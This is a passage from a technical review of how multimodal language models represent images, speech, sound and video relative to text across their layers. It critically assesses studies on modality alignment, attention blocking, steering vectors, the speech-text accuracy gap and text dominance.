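Although the hidden states lay apart, the two modalities relied on many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord scored every weight by its own size and the size of the activations it multiplies, then kept the highest-scoring weights for each dataset. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The selections for two datasets of questions about images overlapped by 0.69. The selection for one of these datasets overlapped by 0.67 with that for a set of sound recordings and by 0.65 with that for plain captions. The experiment kept either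 50% or 70% of the weights, and two random selections would overlap by 0.33 at the first level and 0.54 at the second. Part of the overlap is automatic, because the score includes the weight's own size, which is the same for every input. Stronger evidence is that the selections were interchangeable. When Shukor and Cord removed 30% of the weights from a captioning model, using a selection made for image questions lowered a standard caption score by only about one point.

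One explanation for how image and text hidden states can occupy separate cones despite shared weights is that each layer adds only a small update to the hidden state. The updates for images and text were more alike than the hidden states themselves, especially after attention, but the starting vectors were so different that adding the updates left the hidden states in separate cones.

### Convergence in the last layers

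When training also updates the language model, image tokens can end up closer to text. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained the encoder, projector and language model together and tracked the image tokens through Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest language model they used. They compared a LLaVA-style design with the two designs that inject image features at every layer.

In a projection onto the three directions along which the hidden states vary most, the LLaVA-style model's images and text formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the final ones. In both injected designs, the image features stayed apart from the text at every depth. CKA between layers was consistent with this. The LLaVA-style image tokens changed smoothly, most of all in the later layers, while the injected features changed abruptly from one layer to the next. The abrupt changes are unsurprising, since nothing links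 the separate projections that the layers receive.

The plot shows only three directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so two clouds that overlap in it may be far apart in other directions. But independent evidence supports the convergence. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) measured cosine similarity in the full space of LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA-1.5. The median similarity between image and text tokens rose from 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last.

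It is less clear that the merging helps the model answer. Text tokens attend to an image token through its key and value, which each layer computes from the previous layer's output. No text token attends to the last layer's output for an image token, and LLaVA-style training computes no loss on it. The last layers prepare hidden states for conversion into words. Image tokens pass through the same weights, so their hidden states may become more like those of text tokens as a by-product.

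Image tokens lie on a grid, so Suharitdamrong and colleagues could treat each dimension of the hidden states like a picture and separate slow changes across the grid from sharp changes between neighbouring squares. In the LLaVA-style model, the share of sharp changes grew through the early and middle layers, was highest for documents and charts, and dropped at the end. They then filtered out the sharpest changes in one quarter of the layers at a time. Filtering either of the two middle quarters reduced accuracy most on charts and on text in images, but had little effect on general-knowledge questions. The injected designs, which had fewer sharp changes to begin with, were much less affected. The LLaVA-style model therefore relies on fine detail in its image tokens well before those tokens merge with text.

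Image tokens may also resemble text much earlier than the plots indicate. Researchers using the logit lens had found that image tokens become readable as words only in late layers, but that method can miss information in earlier ones. *LatentLens* (2026) instead compares image tokens with the hidden states of words in context. For a patch showing a church tower, the nearest matches at every layer were accurate phrases such as "large tower with clocks", while the logit lens produced sensible words only in late layers. For another patch, the nearest match was "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word but a poor description of the patch. The similarity to the nearest text usually grew with depth. However, every vector has a nearest neighbour, even if it is far away, so readable matches in early layers don't rule out separate cones.

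### Which tokens carry the image to the text

Serra and colleagues also asked how information passes from images to text when a model's representations of the two stay separate. They studied two native multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, which turn images into discrete tokens and can generate both images and text. They compared these with LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, which all started from existing language models. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images.

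In Chameleon, the median cosine between image and text tokens stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it fell from 0.2 to about 0. A clustering algorithm found no clusters containing both image and text tokens in either model, but it did find them in the late layers of the four adapted models.

All these models place a special marker after the image. The marker can attend to every image token before it, and the text that follows can attend to the marker. To find which tokens hold a picture's content, Serra and colleagues used pictures of 100 kinds of animal and measured what share of each picture's 30 nearest neighbours showed the same animal. For the marker, the share rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, while the ordinary image tokens lost information about the animal after about layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share stayed above 0.4 for the ordinary tokens and fell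 below 0.1 for the marker.

Attention weights alone would have given a different answer about which token carries the image's content. In the middle and final layers of Chameleon-7B, 66 to 86% of the attention from text to the image went to the last ordinary image token, but that token's nearest neighbours in representation space were almost unrelated to the animal shown.

Serra and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending either to the marker or to all the other image tokens. The table gives accuracy on image questions, a quality score for captions and an overlap score for naming animals.

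| Model | Blocked attention | Questions | Captions | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | To the marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | To all other image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | To the marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | To all other image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
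| | To the marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| | To all other image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon-7B, the text gets most of its information about an image from a single token, the end-of-image marker. When the text could not attend to this marker, the model could hardly caption a picture, even though the text could still attend to every other image token. LLaVA-OneVision and the other adapted models showed the opposite pattern, relying more on the other image tokens than on the marker. Emu3 lies in between. Serra and colleagues write that the marker matters more than the other tokens in both native models, but Emu3's performance on image questions fell more when they blocked the other tokens than when they blocked the marker.

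Activation patching confirmed that the marker can determine the answer. When Serra and colleagues replaced the marker's hidden state with the one from a picture of a different animal, Chameleon preferred the new animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in 75%. The same swap had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

Training produces the bottleneck and can also remove it. After Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a native model with the marker hidden from the text, it answered questions and wrote captions almost as well without the marker as with it. The cause of the bottleneck is uncertain. Chameleon and Emu3, which both have it, were trained from scratch, generate images, and use tokenizers that capture local visual detail more than meaning. Generating images isn't enough to cause it, because Janus and VILA-U generate images without a bottleneck. Testing Apertus 1.5, which feeds similar discrete tokens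 to a language model already trained on text, could help separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of training from scratch.

### When the text reads the image

Blocking attention at every layer shows which tokens matter, but not at which depth. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, therefore blocked it in nine neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how far the probability of a correct answer fell. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probability $p$ before and $\hat p$ after the blocking, the relative change is

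$$\Delta=\frac{\hat p^{1/L}-p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}\times 100$$

The $L$-th root keeps long answers comparable with short ones. If each token in a 125-token answer becomes 5% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%, but $\Delta$ is −5%.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, image information moved to the text tokens in two stages, starting in the earliest layers. In Llama 3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that injects image features through cross-attention, this happened at the first layers with cross-attention blocks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it happened in the middle layers. Much of the information then moved from the text tokens to the last token of the sequence. For captions and for questions about text in images, the last token also received information directly from the image in all three models.

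Words also varied in how much they depended on the image. In captions from LLaVA-1.5, blocking attention from text to image lowered the probability of "another" by 70% and of "near" by 55%, but lowered that of "food" by only about 1%. Saporita and colleagues explain that "food" mostly came after "a plate of" or "a bowl of", so the model could predict it from the words already written.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found evidence that image information is read much later. They mainly tested PaliGemma-3B, an adapted model with 18 layers and 1,024 image tokens, on 100 to 200 samples. The image tokens barely changed in the first ten layers, while the text tokens changed abruptly at layer 7. The last token attended little to the image until the final layers. They infer from this that the model processes the text first and only then retrieves information from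 the image.

They attribute this to a difference in semantic density, or how much meaning a token carries when it enters the language model. An encoder has already processed the image, so the neighbours of a vector for a blueberry in a fruit bowl are visually related patches from the start. A word's vector comes straight from the lookup table, and its neighbours are mostly variants of the same word. Text therefore needs more processing in the early layers.

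In one of two experiments meant to support this account, Shanbhag and colleagues copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The average was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They take this as proof that image tokens hardly change across the layers. But the text tokens include the last token, whose final hidden state directly determines the next word, so replacing it with an early state was bound to ruin the prediction. Image tokens in late layers can affect the output only through the few layers that remain, so the effect would also be small if those layers made little use of the image tokens. Copying the early image states into the middle layers changed the output more, with a KL divergence of 0.89.

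In the other experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues chose eight meaningful words from each caption, found the image token most similar to each word at the input, and replaced it with the word's vector. Attention to these positions rose in early, middle and late layers. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, so attention must have risen because word vectors need more processing.

The result has simpler explanations. The language model learned its queries and keys from text, so a real word vector may match them better than a projected image patch does. The replacement may also have changed the meaning, because even the most similar image token can be quite dissimilar to a word vector when the two modalities occupy separate cones. Replacing image tokens with unrelated words, or with other vectors of the same length, would help distinguish these possibilities. After the replacement, attention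 was highest in the late layers, which fits poorly with an account based on early processing.

The evidence that models generally retrieve image information late is weak. Shanbhag and colleagues averaged attention per token, and with 1,024 image tokens, a low average can still add up to a large share of the total. In Qwen2-VL-2B, which they tested as a check, text tokens attended more to image tokens than to other text, the reverse of the pattern in PaliGemma-3B. Saporita and colleagues blocked attention and measured the effect on the answer, which shows where a model uses image information better than attention weights do. They found that all three of their models used it in early or middle layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that even attention weights depended on the task. Their LLaVA-style model attended to the image mainly in shallow layers on general questions, but attention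 stayed high into the deep layers when it had to read text in a picture. There is stronger evidence that text tokens change a great deal in early layers while image tokens change little, since Shukor and Cord observed the same in other models.

### Do words and images share directions?

If images and text use the same directions for the same concepts, a vector derived from a word should predictably affect how the model handles images, and a picture built to match the vector should depict the concept. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested the second prediction in Gemma 3 4B, an adapted model with 34 layers. They took the hidden state of a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image tokens' hidden states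 at that layer, minus the average state for plain grey, pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. They repeated this for more than 100 concepts at seven layers and asked GPT-5 what each picture showed.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons. The question named the category, however, so guessing would identify the right season a quarter of the time, and there were only four seasons to test. Without the category name, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Pictures of famous people and nationalities failed almost completely at every layer, but this does not show that their representations are unaligned, because the search may have missed a suitable picture.

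Wybitul and colleagues did not count pictures that contained the written word instead of the thing it names. These pictures show that the model connects writing in an image with the corresponding text token from the first layer on, but they are not evidence that a drawing of a planet and the word "Jupiter" share a direction.

Text and image hidden states can lie in separate cones and still align at layer 1, because alignment is measured after subtracting each modality's average. Suppose the word "apple" has the hidden state (10, 0, 1) and a photograph of an apple has (0, 10, 1). Their cosine is about 0.01, so they look unrelated. If the average word is (10, 0, 0) and the average image is (0, 10, 0), subtracting each average leaves (0, 0, 1) in both cases. Both modalities then represent apples with the same direction, and the cosine is 1.

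In Gemma 3's middle layers (15 and 20), the search produced hardly any recognisable pictures. Around the same depth, the model's representations of the words "apple" and "orange" were closer to those of white noise than to those of photographs of either fruit. A few categories partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. InternVL3-8B, which Wybitul and colleagues tested only on animals, showed no such collapse. The collapse may therefore reflect a peculiarity of Gemma 3 or of how the search works there.

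Steering can test whether a vector derived from text affects how a model processes images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a demonstration with PaliGemma2-10B and a yellow-orange picture. The researchers took a vector for "red" from Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model of the kind PaliGemma 2 is built on, and added it to the image tokens at layer 20. At a strength of 25, the model still called the picture yellow-orange. At 50 it answered "orange", and at 75 "red". The "orange" answer is the most informative, because a vector that only forced the word "red" into the output would be less likely to produce an intermediate color.

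The same researchers derived vectors for counting and for spatial relations from 20 sentences each, such as "There are three apples". Adding the counting vector to Idefics3-8B raised its accuracy on pictures of simple 3D objects from 59.8% to 94.0%. The best spatial vectors improved accuracy on a test of object positions by 15.8 points. Across all tests, the simplest type of vector improved scores by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt.

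The gains are weaker evidence of a shared space than the colour demonstration. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength by search, and used a small validation set to decide whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both. Steering text tokens may improve results by helping the model interpret the question. Random vectors of the same length, put through the same search, would be a stricter baseline than prompts.

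Deng and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, with vectors from images that they added at the last token. This is a text position, so their experiments concern image information after the text has read it. Steering succeeded in only 26% of cases for visual styles such as cartoons and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice, less than half the rate for physical objects. The layer mattered as well. In Gemma 3, vectors for objects worked best either in the middle or near the end, and those for abstract concepts mostly near the end. (Vectors for emotions, which had the highest success rate, belong with the emotion-related states discussed later.)

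Deng and colleagues conclude from the success rates that the models store objects in a few specific layers and spread abstract concepts across many. Their index of how evenly an effect is spread runs from 0 for a single layer to 1 for all layers equally, and it was 0.07 for objects and 0.43 for abstract concepts. But when they measured how much the vector raised the concept's score inside the model, the index for objects was 0.93. Object vectors therefore had an internal effect at almost every layer but made the word appear in the answer at only a few, so the success rates are weak evidence about where a model stores objects.

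### Translated into text, or read by it

In LLaVA-style adapted models, image tokens are only partly like text. They keep a large component that text lacks and hold fine spatial detail in the middle layers, but for at least some concepts they seem to use directions that also have a meaning for text, possibly from the first layer on. A good encoder and projector may produce much of this overlap before the tokens reach the language model. Text tokens usually take in image information before the image and text cones merge, so the merging can't be what makes that information usable.

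Injected designs clearly support the other reading. In the models of Suharitdamrong and colleagues, image features stay separate from text at every layer, and the text tokens have to use them in that form. Llama 3.2-Vision works similarly and succeeds on the same tasks as LLaVA-1.5, which shows that a model can use images well without turning them into text-like tokens.

Chameleon and Emu3 also keep image and text representations apart, even though both models process image and text tokens with the same layers from the start of training, so training on both modalities together doesn't guarantee a shared space. In Chameleon, image information reaches the text mostly as a summary in one token, which may leave out details that would be preserved if the information were spread across many tokens.

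The steering results don't show whether the models normally depend on a shared direction when they process a picture. A researcher could test this by deriving a direction for "red" from text, removing it from the image tokens, and checking whether the model stops recognising red objects but still recognises blue ones.

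## What happens to speech and tone of voice inside the model

A spoken question carries words and a manner of speaking, which includes tone, pace and emotion. To study the words, researchers compare a recording with its transcript. The transcript leaves out the manner of speaking, so they study that by comparing recordings of the same sentence spoken in different styles.

### Spoken and written words

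Models usually answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones. To study this gap, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, connected Whisper's encoder to four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model in two ways, once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On spoken questions, the eight resulting models scored about 25 points lower on average than the original language models did on text. Training accounted for about 9 of those points, because the new models also scored that much lower than the originals on written questions. The other 16 points were the difference between the new models' scores on written and spoken questions.

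Xiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each recording and each transcript, then compared the two averages at every layer. Cosine similarity rose with depth in all the models, and it also rose during training. Euclidean distance increased with depth too, fastest in the deep layers. They conclude that speech and text vectors become more alike in direction but differ more in magnitude. The distances alone don't establish the difference in magnitude, because they also grow when speech and text vectors lengthen equally.

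An average over a whole recording can also hide which words match. For each text token, Xiang and colleagues therefore looked for the most similar speech token. The matches moved through the recording in nearly the same order as the words (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect order), although nothing in the training explicitly required this. Their Alignment Path Score averages the similarity of these best matches over all $T_t$ text tokens and $L$ layers. With cosine similarity, it is

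$$\mathrm{APS}=\frac{1}{L\,T_t}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{T_t}\max_i\,\cos\big(h^{s}_{\ell,i},\,h^{t}_{\ell,j}\big)$$

where $h^s$ and $h^t$ are the hidden states of speech and text tokens. In the LoRA models, a higher score went with a smaller accuracy gap. A straight line through the data accounted for 81% of the variation in the gap, compared with 75% for the simpler comparison of averages. In the fully trained models, the averages accounted for only 39%, and the new score did about as well.

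However, the data points were checkpoints from the same few training runs. In the smallest LoRA model, the gap fell from 33.5 to 15.6 points between training steps 2,000 and 10,000. Similarity also rises during training, so the gap and similarity could be correlated even if neither affects the other.

To test for a causal effect, Xiang and colleagues changed the three speech tokens that matched the text worst. They adjusted each token's vector to match either the direction or the length of its text counterpart. The table shows percent accuracy on one set of questions.

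| Model and training | Text | Speech | Speech, direction changed | Speech, length changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, all weights | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 31.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 42.9 |

Changing the direction helped three of the four models, while changing the length helped only one. Direction therefore seems to matter more, but the new directions came from the correct transcript, so they also gave the models information about the words. In one example, a model had mistaken "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered correctly after the change. The change may have helped only because it replaced a misheard word with part of the transcript.

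### Why similar geometry did not give equal answers

Hsu and colleagues asked whether a model that represents speech and text similarly also answers them equally well. They matched speech tokens to text tokens once per question, at a single layer, and used that matching to compute CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, for every pair of layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, open models of around 7 billion parameters, the early speech layers did not resemble any text layer, but similarity rose in the middle layers and formed a broad band. On SpeechMMLU, a set of spoken knowledge questions, each speech layer in the band was about equally similar to six text layers. The band also appeared when they used one speech token per word instead of an average, and shuffling the text positions clearly weakened it.

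Despite this match, Qwen2.5-Omni was less accurate on speech in three of four kinds of reasoning question:

| Task | Text | Speech | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.0 |
| Order of adjectives | 75.2% | 72.0% | 3.2 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 64.8% | 56.8% | 8.0 |
| Chains of true and false statements | 89.6% | 52.0% | 37.6 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model follows a chain of written statements well but does little better than chance when the statements are spoken. The zero gap for directions is weak evidence that the model handles speech as well as text, because it is not much better than chance in either form.

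Similar geometry can coexist with such different results partly because the CKA scores measure how the tokens within a question relate to one another. The answer to a chain of statements depends on who called whom a liar, and confusing two names could reverse it while hardly changing the overall arrangement of the tokens. The answer also forms later, at the last token of the prompt. In the last six layers, the margin of the correct answer over its competitor was on average 0.14 larger for text on the 233 questions the model got right only in writing, and 0.23 larger for speech on the 107 it got right only when spoken. Such a difference is almost inevitable, because Hsu and colleagues sorted the questions by which version the model answered correctly. It helps show where the two versions diverge, but it doesn't explain why they do.

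Attention may be part of the explanation. On SpeechMMLU, 90% of the last token's attention in the final layers was spread over 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. As described earlier, concentrating this attention made the model favour one answer more strongly, whether or not it was correct. Shortening the input by playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected the answers to 61 of the 178 questions that the model had answered correctly only as text, and cutting out silences corrected 68. But each change raised overall accuracy by only about two points, so it also introduced new errors.

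Across models, a closer match did not reliably mean a smaller gap. Qwen2-Audio had no clear band of similar middle layers, and its gap on SpeechMMLU was 43 points, compared with 3 for Qwen2.5-Omni. But on the reasoning questions, Qwen2-Audio had the smaller gap, at 2 points compared with 13.

### Matching length and meaning separately

A speech projector usually has to both shorten the speech sequence and map it into the language model's vector space. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these tasks. During training, software gives the projector the transcript's token count, and the projector produces that many speech tokens. Each speech token is then paired with a text token, and training pulls their vectors towards the same direction at the input and at four deeper layers. Training also teaches the model to respond to speech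 as the original language model responds to a text description of that speech. In use, a small separate network estimates the token count from the recording.

The method raised CKA between speech and text at the language model's input to 0.64, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for four earlier models. The new model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 52.9% on spoken multiple-choice reasoning, compared with 33.9% for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. Much of this lead must come from something other than the loss that aligns speech with text, because a version trained without that loss still scored 52.0%. A version with a fixed rate of three tokens per second scored 52.4%. Removing the loss and fixing the rate each had a larger effect on how well the model followed written instructions about a recording.

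Greater similarity between speech and text did not always improve performance. When Kim and colleagues used a stricter loss that also pushed each speech token away from non-matching text tokens, CKA rose to 0.71 but reasoning accuracy fell to 48.8%. Another loss gave a CKA of 0.67 and an accuracy of 48.5%. Kim and colleagues suggest that forcing speech to resemble text too closely can remove information that a transcript lacks. This may be only part of the reason, because the stricter loss also slightly lowered scores on tasks that depend mainly on the words.

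The model still did better with text when only the words mattered, scoring 58.9% on the reasoning questions. On MMSU, a benchmark that includes questions about stress, pauses and emotion, it scored 53.9% with speech but 34.4% with text. Hsu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with speech than with text on MMSU's reasoning questions, although differences in how the model formatted its answers contributed to the gap. Speech input can therefore produce better results than text when the manner of speaking matters, provided the model uses that information.

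### How much speaking style survives

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tracks speaking style through three models that answer in text and through Whisper's encoder alone. Four speakers recorded the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispering. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to identify the style from the average hidden state of the audio tokens, then tested it on a speaker left out of its training data. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

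In all four encoders, the probe's accuracy at identifying style started at around 50% and reached 82 to 85% in the later layers. In Whisper, however, representations of the same sentences in two different styles had a CKA of at least 0.92 at every layer, even as probe accuracy rose. The sentences kept nearly the same arrangement in every style, and smaller differences were enough for the probe to identify the style.

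The models diverged after the encoder. The last column of the table shows how often each model named the right style when asked to describe the tone.

| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, start of decoder | Probe, middle | Probe, last layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 82% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85% | 81% | 78% | 74% | 54% |
| Chroma-4B | 85% | 57% | 80% | 60% | 23% |

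Qwen2-Audio preserved information about speaking style almost perfectly through its language model but made little use of it in its answers. Qwen2.5-Omni lost more of this information but named the style much more often. It recognised 94% of whispered recordings, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio, and 85% of laughing ones, compared with 17%. The information that remains in a model's final hidden states is therefore a poor guide to what the model will use in its answers.

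Chroma's figures are harder to interpret. The probes skipped the 36-layer language model that sits between the encoder and the later components and probably produces Chroma's text answers. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the later components reconstruct the style from context, which would explain the rise from 57% to 80%. But the speakers read the same sentences in every style, so the style can't be inferred from the words alone. More likely, the probe missed information that was already present, or the information arrived by another route.

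The difference between 85% and 20% also overstates how much information about tone the models leave unused. The probe learned the seven labels from examples, while the models described the tone freely and software sorted their descriptions by keyword. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which was counted as wrong even though it fit the slow, quiet delivery.

A second measure does not depend on choosing the right label. It asks whether a model's description of the tone $\hat t$ varies more with the sentence $x$ or with the style $e$:

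$$\text{leakage ratio}=\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t,x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t,x)+\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t,e)}$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when one completely determines the other. A ratio near 1 means the model's description depends mostly on the words. The ratio was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma, for example, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughter.

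The ratio is biased upwards because there are many more sentences than styles. When Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven topics, the ratio fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02. They note that the order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma moved from mostly following the words to mostly following the voice. Qwen2-Audio is the only model that clearly follows the words.

Researchers attribute the success of Qwen2.5-Omni to its training to produce speech as well as text. That training would make information about how people speak useful to a model, but the two Qwen models also have different projectors and language models. Chroma was also trained to produce speech, and even to clone voices, yet its text answers rarely reflected the speaker's style.

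### When only the emotion changes

Choosing a suitable reply is a harder test than naming a tone. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) used a speech synthesiser to voice each of 189 sentences with two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. A model received one recording and had to choose between two spoken replies, one suited to each emotion. The words were identical in both versions, so a model that relied on them alone would be right half the time. The experiment measures only outputs, so it could include closed models.

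When told to pay attention to emotion, Gemini-3-Pro chose the right reply in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 54% and Qwen2.5-Omni in only 47%, even though Qwen2.5-Omni identified speaking style better than the other models Koduru and colleagues tested. When the models were given both recordings and had to match them with the replies, Gemini-3-Pro reached 91%, but the other two stayed below 60%.

Comparing two recordings is easier than judging one. If the only benefit were having two noisy impressions instead of one, a standard calculation would predict an improvement from 65% to about 71%. Gemini-3-Pro improved much more than that. A general preference for one of the replies could explain some of the extra improvement, since it can decide the answer when there is one recording but not when the model has to use both replies.

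Miller and colleagues also tested each step separately. They asked each model to name the emotion, then told it the emotion in writing and asked it to choose a reply. In the cases where Gemini-3-Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated, no model scored above 55% with a single version. Human listeners were right in 88 to 92% of these cases. Listeners scored 62 to 100% on the single sentences, so some of those emotions were probably ambiguous. Synthetic speech does not seem to be the main problem, because human recordings of the single sentences produced a very similar pattern of errors.

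### Music, other sounds and video

A barking dog or a piece of music has no transcript, and a description leaves out most of the sound, so researchers have to look for recognisable content in the hidden states. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to the audio tokens of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B while it processed videos. In the last five layers, the tokens could be read as words for sources of sound, such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. Actions such as "typing" appeared less consistently, and descriptions of music such as "rock music" were rare. This may mean that the model represents music poorly, or only that a single word rarely captures its representation of music.

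Half of the 500 videos had a soundtrack from another video. For these, the readable words matched 61% of what was audible and the model's captions matched only 23%, as scored by a language model judge. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the model represents the sounds but fails to use them. The two scores are not directly comparable, because words collected from many audio tokens have more chances to include the right sound than one caption does.

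The readable words also appear in layers too late to show much about what the model uses. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) blocked all attention from text to audio and video in the last five layers of the same model, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos stayed at 42%. For these questions, at least, the text tokens already held the audio and video information the model needed. Without the block, the last token attended strongly to some video tokens in those layers, but these had unusually long vectors that drew attention without supplying useful information.

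Blocking attention in seven layers at a time showed how information moves through the model. In the early and middle layers, it moved between video frames, and on some questions also between the video and the audio. Information from both then moved to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token in the late layers. Saporita and colleagues found a similar route for images. Audio contributed most when the question was about what someone had said or whether they had spoken. When the answer was a person's appearance, most of the information came from the video, even if the question was about who spoke most quietly.

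The experiment used only questions the model had answered correctly. With four options and 42% accuracy, nearly half of those answers could have been lucky guesses, which would make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

Blocking attention between different parts of the soundtrack had little effect, probably because the encoder had already combined them. More generally, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) points out that probes in the language model cannot show whether that model processed the acoustic signal itself or received the result from an encoder. Researchers can separate the two in Gemma-4-12B, which projects short pieces of sound directly into the language model.

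When a prompt contained several independent images and recordings, their information reached the answer along parallel routes. In both arrangements, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues could discard the audio and video tokens partway through the layers, once the text tokens' hidden states held the information needed for the answer, with little or no loss of accuracy.

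## Which input wins when text, images and sound disagree

A multimodal model's inputs can conflict. A caption may name the wrong object, a document may contradict what the model learned in training, or a question may assume something that the video does not show. Researchers often report that text wins such conflicts, which they call text dominance. Some measure how the model divides its attention between the inputs, while others check which input its answer matches. The two methods can give opposite results.

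### Attention per token

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured attention in models for images, video, audio, time series (measurements at successive moments) and graphs (networks of linked items). While a model writes its answer, each new token divides its attention among the input tokens. Let $A_T$ and $A_O$ be the total attention on text tokens and on other tokens, and $n_T$ and $n_O$ the numbers of those tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the attention on an average text token with that on an average non-text token. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

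$$\mathrm{MDI}=\frac{A_T/n_T}{A_O/n_O},\qquad \mathrm{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{n_T/(n_T+n_O)}$$

For both the MDI and the AEI, a value above 1 counts as text dominance. Suppose 60 text tokens receive 80% of the attention and 576 image tokens receive 20%. An average text token then gets 1.33% and an average image token 0.035%, so the MDI is 38.4. Text makes up 60 of the 636 tokens, or 9.4%, so the AEI is 0.80/0.094, or about 8.5.

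Now reverse the shares, so that the image receives 80% of the attention. The MDI is still 2.4 and the AEI 2.1. Both indices indicate text dominance even though four-fifths of the attention goes to the image, because the image has so many more tokens. The AEI also adds little independent evidence. If $q$ is text's share of the tokens, then for any single input

$$\mathrm{AEI}=\frac{\mathrm{MDI}}{1+q\,(\mathrm{MDI}-1)}$$

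so the two indices are always on the same side of 1.

The table gives results for the last two layers of six models, with average token counts.

| Model and input | Text tokens | Other tokens | MDI | Attention on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 119 | 3,584 | 33.1 | 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 117 | 576 | 15.6 | 28% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 | 2,339 | 157.5 | 51% |
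| Qwen2-Audio-7B, speech | 71 | 80 | 1.2 | 49% |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67 | 33 | 3.5 | 8% |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 597 | 25 | 0.2 | 14% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance is widespread, with graphs as an exception. The attention shares in the last column suggest a different ranking. The graph model gives 86% of its attention to text despite having the lowest MDI, while the video model, which has by far the highest MDI, divides its attention about equally between text and video.

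The paper attributes the graph exception to how much information each graph token holds. That may be right, but the graph prompts also contain about 600 text tokens, many more than the other prompts. The long text may have lowered the average attention per text token, just as thousands of image tokens lower the average for images.

Wu and colleagues also report that text dominance typically grows with depth. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MDI rose from 2.3 in the first two layers to 21.1 in the middle layers and 33.1 at the end. In the 72-billion-parameter version, it peaked at 92.2 in the middle layers and fell to 24.5 by the end. The values for speech and time series were also highest in the middle layers. The late-layer value of 28.39 for the image model Kimi-VL may have a misplaced decimal point, because the reported averages per token imply about 2.8.

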